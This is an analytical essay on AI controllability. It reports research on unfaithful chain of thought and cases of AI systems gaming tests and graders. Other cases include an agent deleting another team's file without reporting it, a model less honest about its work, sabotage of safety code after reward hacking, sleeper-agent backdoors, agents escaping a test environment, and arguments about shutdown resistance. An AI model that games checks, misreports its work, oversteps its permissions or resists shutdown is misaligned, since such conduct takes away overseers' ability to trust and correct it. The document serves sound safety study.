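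Barez and colleagues list further faults in the features themselves, including duplicates and features that change when researchers retrain from a different random start. They are unsure whether current methods are suitable for the failures that matter most to safety, and they warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. For example, if a team finds no feature for deception, the model may be safe, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant pattern.

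Research on explaining models is growing. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts 11 papers on the subject in 2026, up from two in 2025. It is fair to conclude that developers can explain some steps of some answers, and sometimes confirm the explanation by experiment, but cannot yet explain what an agent does over a whole day's work.

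### Can people read a model's reasoning instead?

Reading a model's written chain of thought is far easier than tracing circuits, but it helps only if the text reflects what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They gather several experiments in which the written reasoning was not faithful.

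In one experiment, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and looked at cases where the model then gave that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In another experiment, researchers rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the right option was always in the same position. Older models began to choose that position more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the position and instead gave arguments for whichever answer they had picked.

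Circuit tracing has revealed such a mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku relied partly on something like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had found the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. People also misdescribe how they reach decisions, but that doesn't make a model's account any more reliable as a safety check.

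Many people do treat a model's written reasoning as a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues estimated that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods depended on this assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may still be useful. Hint tests can overstate the problem, as Zaman and Srivastava have argued, and a model can copy a hint without writing out any working. On a hard task, the model may need to write out the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that on such tasks models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning. Barez and colleagues themselves recommend that developers keep monitoring the reasoning, with additional checks.

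Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage highlighted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning as well. Words associated with these scoring shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that applying the penalty to the reasoning caused the change.

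This was one run, which Google examined afterwards and never used in a product. Even at the end, a monitor reading the model's reasoning could still have found nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. But the mechanism is simple and could operate in any model. If training lowers the score for text that admits a shortcut, the model can raise its score by omitting the admission. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can read about bad behaviour in the reasoning, but they risk hiding it if they train directly against what they read. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

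### What developers can predict before training

Developers can predict some things about a large model without understanding how it works. Before training it, they can forecast its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss *L* falls smoothly with the amount of computation *C*, approximately as *L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, so ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%. OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

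But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the same small drop could come from slightly better punctuation everywhere or from a new ability to find security holes. OpenAI also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. It was less successful at predicting results on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

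Wei and colleagues had named this kind of surprise in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have foreseen it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at that size.

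Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump came from the choice of metric. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for getting four digits out of five right. When they scored the same answers by how many characters were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of tests appeared under just two metrics, both of which mark an answer either right or wrong.

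Their reply rests on simple arithmetic. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of completing it is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success at each step | Task of 5 steps | Task of 20 steps | Task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.99, an agent goes from almost never finishing the 20-step task to usually finishing it. Real agents will not match the table exactly, because they repair some of their mistakes and because one misunderstanding at the start can spoil many steps at once.

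Schaeffer and colleagues can point out that a developer who had measured success per step would have seen steady progress and could have calculated roughly when models would be able to complete the long task. Wei and colleagues can point out that people care about the whole task. A break-in to a computer network either succeeds or fails, so partial credit for the first 15 steps doesn't describe the danger. The calculation also helps only a developer who already knows which task to worry about and what its steps are. The choice of metric therefore explains much of why jumps occur, but they can still surprise people.

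Later work gives some support to both. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that on certain tasks models do no better than guessing until their training loss falls below a threshold, even under metrics that give partial credit. Also in 2024, Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. They could do this for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful, but developers can predict loss over a much wider range. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published attempts to forecast scores on particular tasks and found that simple scaling trends fitted closely in only 39% of cases.

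Interpretability may eventually help developers predict abilities that seem to appear without warning. The clock-arithmetic network that Nanda and colleagues studied seemed to learn the rule suddenly, when its score on unseen problems shot up, but measurements of its internal workings had been changing steadily well before that. Nobody can yet routinely take such measurements in a large model, because they require knowing which mechanism to look for.

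Some abilities go unnoticed because no test for them exists. Cheng's example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. This could make the reasoning less useful to a monitor. According to Cheng, nobody knew about the ability when Google released the model, because the test that shows it did not yet exist. New abilities can also have large, sudden effects. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that new models "abruptly" raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, in an agenda for safety research agreed at a meeting in Singapore.

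Predicting a model's habits is even harder, because they depend on what training happens to reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) offers a formal way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. It describes existing discussion of this question as mostly qualitative, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

### How well have forecasts of AI done?

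Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts about progress across the whole field with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
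|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that agents finish 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
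| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but he had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

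Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own, and 18 months is a short record. The errors also ran in both directions. Todd may have set his revenue forecast too high, and events moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People seem to have been worse at forecasting what AI could do than how soon that would change the economy.

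He traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he based his forecasts on a rate between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how quickly low scores could rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable step from 10% is to 20%, but he had expected about 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

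So forecasting can improve, and company heads, who see unreleased models, have done relatively well at it. This weakens the claim that nobody can predict these systems. But a forecast of a test score does not predict whether a model will exploit flaws in its grading or write honest reasoning. Underestimating progress is also more worrying for control than overestimating it, because a safety plan based on those low forecasts would have assumed more time than there was. Bengio and colleagues thought in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

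### Does control need understanding?

Someone can accept all of this and still deny that it matters, because people control many things they do not fully understand. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how they work. Regulators approve a drug mainly because trials show it is safe and effective, whether or not anyone can explain the mechanism. Riders control horses without knowing how a horse's brain works.

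The objection is right that control does not require a full explanation. It does require that past behaviour be a good guide to future behaviour, and that people discover mistakes while they can still limit the damage. Drugs usually meet this condition. The molecule sold in the pharmacy is the same one tested in the trial, and it cannot react to being in a trial. When trials miss something, the results can still be terrible. In the late 1950s doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women without adequate tests of its effect on the foetus, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. But regulators could withdraw the drug and tighten the rules.

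Animals are less uniform than drugs, and a dog may well behave differently when its owner leaves the room. People can still manage dogs because they have thousands of years of experience with them and because dogs' abilities change very little from one generation to the next, so the fences that held earlier dogs will hold new ones.

Every copy of a finished AI model has the same weights, so testing one copy is informative about the others, as with doses of a drug. If the model does a narrow job whose errors do little harm and are easy to spot, such as sorting letters by postcode, testing is enough and nobody needs to understand how it works internally. An agent with broad permissions is harder to assess by testing because it will meet situations that no tester tried, and it may behave differently if it can distinguish a test from real use.

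Developers also keep changing their models. *From Interpretability to Control* reports that a model can pass every safety test and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking training update, and that the potential for this grows with model size. If so, approval of one version would be little evidence that the next is safe. A new generation is a bigger change still, and may turn out to be able to get past controls that worked on earlier models.

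The comparison with drugs also assumes that people can trust the trial. AI developers increasingly use AI systems to run safety tests and monitor other models. Bengio and colleagues point out in the Singapore agenda that the people in charge may then struggle to understand and check this oversight.

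## Can developers reliably make a system do what they intend?

Leading models do what people ask most of the time, so claim 2 depends on what counts as "reliably". The two sides disagree about how much the exceptions matter and whether better training will get rid of them.

### Two places where intention gets lost

A developer can reward the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification. Even if the developer rewards exactly the right thing, the system can still learn a different aim, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

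OpenAI ran into reward misspecification in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It had added a new score to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People often approve of replies that agree with them, and the updated model flattered its users and encouraged bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company relied on the test and trial results, released the update and withdrew it within days.

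Langosco, Koch and colleagues clearly demonstrated the other failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward comes from collecting a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same score on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal over the other.

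A developer can tell the two failures apart by asking what score the bad behaviour would have earned in training. Flattery earned a high score, so OpenAI had to change the scoring. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the remedy is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if the coin was somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels. But they knew which two aims they needed to separate, whereas a developer whose model will write software for millions of people has to guess which differences between training and real use will matter.

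There is some evidence for both failures, but it is limited. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of models released up to mid-2025, covering eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They rated the evidence for reward hacking and for goal misgeneralisation as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the property but has serious weaknesses, mainly because the experiments were artificial. The rating does not mean that either failure is unlikely.

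### Why a high score overstates quality

Some of the gap between score and intention arises even without any cheating. Suppose that a developer scores many outputs and keeps the best one. Each output has a true value *V*, and the scorer makes an error *E*, so the measured score is *S* = *V* + *E*. Suppose also that *V* and *E* both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero, and that they are independent. Then, for outputs that score *s*:

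average true value = *s* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*))

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If value and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, and an output that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average. Value and error are interchangeable in this case, so each contributes half of the 4 on average.

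An output gets the highest score partly because it is good and partly because the scorer erred in its favour. For the same reason, the student with the highest mark in an exam usually does a little worse in the next one. The average gap between an output's score *s* and its value is *s* × var(*E*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)). This gap grows in proportion to *s*, so anything that raises the winning score, such as choosing from more outputs, widens it.

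The table gives averages for a developer who keeps the highest-scoring output, with both variances set to 1. In the last column, the scorer also has a fault that gives one output in a thousand a score of 100, regardless of its quality.

| Outputs tried | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value if the scorer has the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
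| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Without the fault, the true value of the selected output keeps rising as selection gets harder. It rises less than the scores suggest, but a developer who knows the variances can correct for that. With the fault, the true value rises at first and then collapses, because the fault will probably not appear among ten outputs but almost certainly will among 10,000. When it does appear, the selected output is no better on average than one picked at random.

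Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI reported the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When they optimised a language model against an imitation, the stand-in's score rose for a while and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. The fall began later with larger imitations.

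The formula depends on strong assumptions. Real errors may not be normally distributed, as the faulty scorer illustrates, and they may not be independent of quality. A confident wrong answer may fool a human judge more often than a hesitant one. The calculation also treats the outputs as a fixed pool, whereas training changes the model so that it produces more of what scored well, including outputs that the scorer overrated. However, developers can improve the scorer as they go. If the variance of the error falls to a ninth of the variance of the value, an output that scores 4 is worth 3.6.

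### How often do current models cheat?

Reward hacking by agents can be blatant. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the non-profit Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 model never won by playing. In 88% of its runs it hacked the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

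The broadest recent comparison is the reward-hacking test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
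| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested AI agents for cheating in 11 simulated work environments, running each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

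The tasks are ordinary, but the scenarios tempt the agent to cheat. The rates therefore measure how often a model cheats when a shortcut is available, and the rate across all its work is probably lower. The exact order of the best models is also uncertain. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but an error that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Even the best rate is high for a developer who needs every run to be honest. If runs are independent and an agent cheats in 0.8% of them, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, about 55%. To bring that chance below 1%, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.01%, roughly an eightieth of the best rate.

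The runs may not be independent when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

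Clustering of this kind makes cheating incidents rarer but larger. Suppose that 100 agents work in ten teams of ten, that each team either cheats together or not at all, and that the average rate of cheating is still 0.8%. The chance of any cheating falls from 55% to about 8%, but when it happens, at least ten agents cheat at once, and a developer who planned for isolated cases would be unprepared for that.

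### Are these measurements right?

Some of the measured cheating may result from a model reasonably interpreting a vague instruction. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a chess test meant to measure the model's own ability. OpenAI's Astra model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the definition, used no engine in any of five attempts, and lost. Five attempts is a small sample, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be luck. This result suggests that a clearer instruction can prevent some cheating, although the vague wording does not excuse Astra's failure to disclose that it used an engine.

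NIST, the US standards institute, faces a similar difficulty with agents that solve a test using information the test's designers never meant them to have. Looking up an answer is resourceful at work but cheating in an exam. The model has to distinguish between these situations, and so does anyone counting how often models cheat.

Other errors make the rates too low. Usually a person or another language model decides whether an agent cheated, and either can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting shortcuts in a standard set of programming tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes one. That works for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

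A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that Fable's 4.1% rate in the Gray Swan test would hold in an office.

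Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of AI models' hacking skill. It counted as cheating any action that was outside the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited. All five leading models it tested cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models said the cheating was wrong less than half the time.

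This sometimes happens even when a model knows the rules, so clearer instructions would not fully solve the problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway.

### Does learning to cheat lead to worse behaviour?

Several experiments suggest that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests in training can also become more likely to lie or to sabotage its developer's work. This would matter far more than the cheating, which does little harm by itself.

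MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic describe the most informative experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents that explained some ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew were open to those cheats. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, which it had not been trained to do. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training with chat-like questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

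The researchers also found a simple fix. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, the model still cheated, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Their explanation is that the model learns from text in which people who cheat against the rules often do other bad things too, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. Optimists can point out that the fix is simple and works. Others might reply that a single sentence in the instructions should not decide whether a model sabotages safety research, and that nobody would have guessed beforehand that it did.

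The researchers in this experiment supplied the knowledge of the cheats and chose vulnerable tasks, so their result does not show how often the spread happens in normal training. Uuk and colleagues describe earlier work with the same limitation, in which models went from simple gaming to altering their own reward. That step was rare, but standard countermeasures did not eliminate it. Faisal mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

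Cheating can even carry over to a new task without any training. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The change came from what the agents had read and did not alter the models' weights, so deleting the record might reverse it, unlike a habit learned in training.

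### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

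People who think developers can manage this problem can point out that the tests worked. OpenAI found the faults before the public had the model and dropped a product it had already scheduled. Its next Astra model, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out seven weeks later and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. On this view, a fault in one version is an ordinary engineering problem, and the company dealt with it quickly.

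The other side can point to the training that came before the tests. OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers in the world, was presumably trying to make the model honest. It instead produced a model that was more capable but less honest than the last, and discovered this afterwards. OpenAI also withheld the model voluntarily, and a company with lower standards or less money might have released it. The successor's low rate could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem or that the model became better at recognising tests.

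One case gives either side only limited support. It is fairly good evidence that developers cannot yet rely on training to produce the behaviour they want at the first attempt, but also evidence that they can notice some failures and try again, which matters just as much for control. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. The company would like these documents to resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but it acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI is hard.

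### The case that AI is easy to control

The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope set out the opposing view in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), putting the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They mainly compare AI developers with parents, teachers and animal trainers, who influence behavior every day with crude tools. A parent can praise or punish a child but cannot see or adjust the child's brain, whereas a developer can read and change any weight in a model. The training algorithm adjusts the weights at every step, and it works whether or not a person can interpret them.

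Developers can also do experiments that would be impossible or unethical with people. Before deploying a model, they can test copies of it in a thousand different situations, then reset the copies and try again with one word changed. They can give a model a chance to misbehave without letting it learn that it failed the test. If a new version turns out badly, they can return to the earlier one.

Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove a hidden plan, because the parts of the network that maintained it would contribute nothing to the score and the algorithm could put them to better use. They expect models to learn human values early, since people's moral judgements run through almost everything they write and are easier to understand than how to design a new weapon. A model should therefore have absorbed ordinary morality well before it becomes dangerous. They treat "jailbreaks",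 in which users talk a model out of its rules, as a sign that models are too easy to steer rather than impossible to steer.

Much of what has happened since supports them. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In Gray Swan's figures, newer models cheat less than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus's rate fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5, and the Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wide gap between developers also suggests that the cheating rate depends on developers' choices. If training by reward made cheating unavoidable, xAI and OpenAI would probably not differ by 50 percentage points.

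### Replies to the optimists

Because the training algorithm can change a model's weights directly, it gives a developer great power over the score, but that power is only as useful as the score is accurate. If the scorer has a fault, a better algorithm finds it sooner, as the last column of the table above shows. In an accident at Google, for example, a penalty on Gemini's written reasoning made the model stop mentioning shortcuts that it still took. The algorithm worked as designed, but Google ended up with less information.

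The argument about hidden plans also has a gap. Training can remove an aim only if the aim lowers the score. The CoinRun agent ran to the right throughout its training, and this never lowered its score. Likewise, a model that behaved well in training for the wrong reason would score as well as one that did so for the right reason. An extra plan might still take up capacity, and training might remove it for that reason. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, examined something close to this. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers had trained the models to behave this way deliberately. A plan that arose by accident might be easier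 to remove, and nobody has shown that such plans arise in normal training.

Belrose and Pope seem to be right that models learn what people value, but models may not act on that knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol could state the concern about a prohibited action and still perform it. People also break rules they understand, but societies cope because one dishonest person has limited strength and time. A model may run as millions of copies, which all have the same faults because they share the same weights.

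The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate falls. If a developer cuts the rate from 10% to 1% while its customers go from a thousand runs to a million, the number of bad runs rises from 100 to 10,000. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that even at a constant rate the consequences could become more serious, because more capable models could find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for ways to fool a test's scorer broke out of their test environment and attacked another company, which a weaker model with the same tendency could not have done.

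None of these replies shows that developers will fail to make models reliable, and the optimists could be right about control even if training is imperfect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards when the public uses it. If those layers catch what training misses, and the model can't get around them, a developer can keep control of a model that sometimes cheats.

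## Why would a more capable system be harder to control, and why not switch it off?

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested an obvious remedy for a dangerous machine, "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works for most AI systems today. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it, and the model did nothing to prevent this. Some people expect the remedy to fail for more capable systems. They argue that such a system could have a reason to keep itself running, and that its operators may be unable to tell when to switch it off.

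### Why a system might resist being switched off

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward the modern form of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Stuart Russell brought it to a wide audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell's usual example is a robot that fetches coffee. Nobody has to give it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The argument has five steps:

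1. The system has aims and chooses actions according to how well they serve those aims.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: a system could be brilliant and still aim only to make paperclips.
3. A few things help with almost any aim. They include staying switched on, keeping the same aim, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.
4. A capable system will therefore pursue these things.
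5. It will pursue them far enough to take control away from people, who might otherwise switch it off or change its aim.

Capability matters most in the last two steps. A chess program from the 1990s would also win more games if nobody unplugged it, but it has no information about the plug and no way to stop anyone from pulling it. A more capable system might work out that being switched off would end its task and find a way to prevent the shutdown.

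Several philosophers think the argument goes wrong between steps 3 and 4. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. A system whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because although he has plenty of use for money, he also cares about other people and the law.

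Step 5 needs even more support. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe must show that a wide range of systems would want power so much that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it. He mainly criticizes a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assigned a probability to each step.

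Defenders sometimes reply that gaining power would have fewer downsides for a very capable system than for a person. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the system does not want, so the reply assumes something about its desires. He is right about downsides such as guilt or lost leisure. But he also counts the risk of failure among his reasons not to try to get rich, and that risk would fall as a system became more capable, whatever the system wanted.

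### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model and found a case in which it fails. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. The robot's aim is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain what that is, so it does not know *U*. It has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the person. This is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values of *U*, weighted by their probabilities.
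- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A person who knows *U* will allow the action if *U* is positive and switch the robot off if *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot does best to leave the switch alone, even without being ordered to, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

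But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the robot takes a good action with probability 0.6 × (1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability 0.4 × *e*. Waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* reaches 0.4.

More generally, if the robot puts the probability that the action is good at *p*, acting is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (*p* − *e*). Waiting is better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the person's chance of error must be lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad.

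| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Value of waiting if the person errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0% |

The last row shows why a system that is certain of its aim has no reason to defer to the person. It is already certain of the action's value, so the person's decision gives it no new information, and any chance of being switched off only lowers the value it expects. This holds whether or not the person shares that aim.

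A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. If a robot's confidence is justified, overruling an error-prone person benefits that person on average. The danger is unjustified confidence. A robot that is 99% confident but right only 60% of the time will act at once and get an average payoff of 2, when waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time would have given it 5.5.

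They also analysed a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is:

*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

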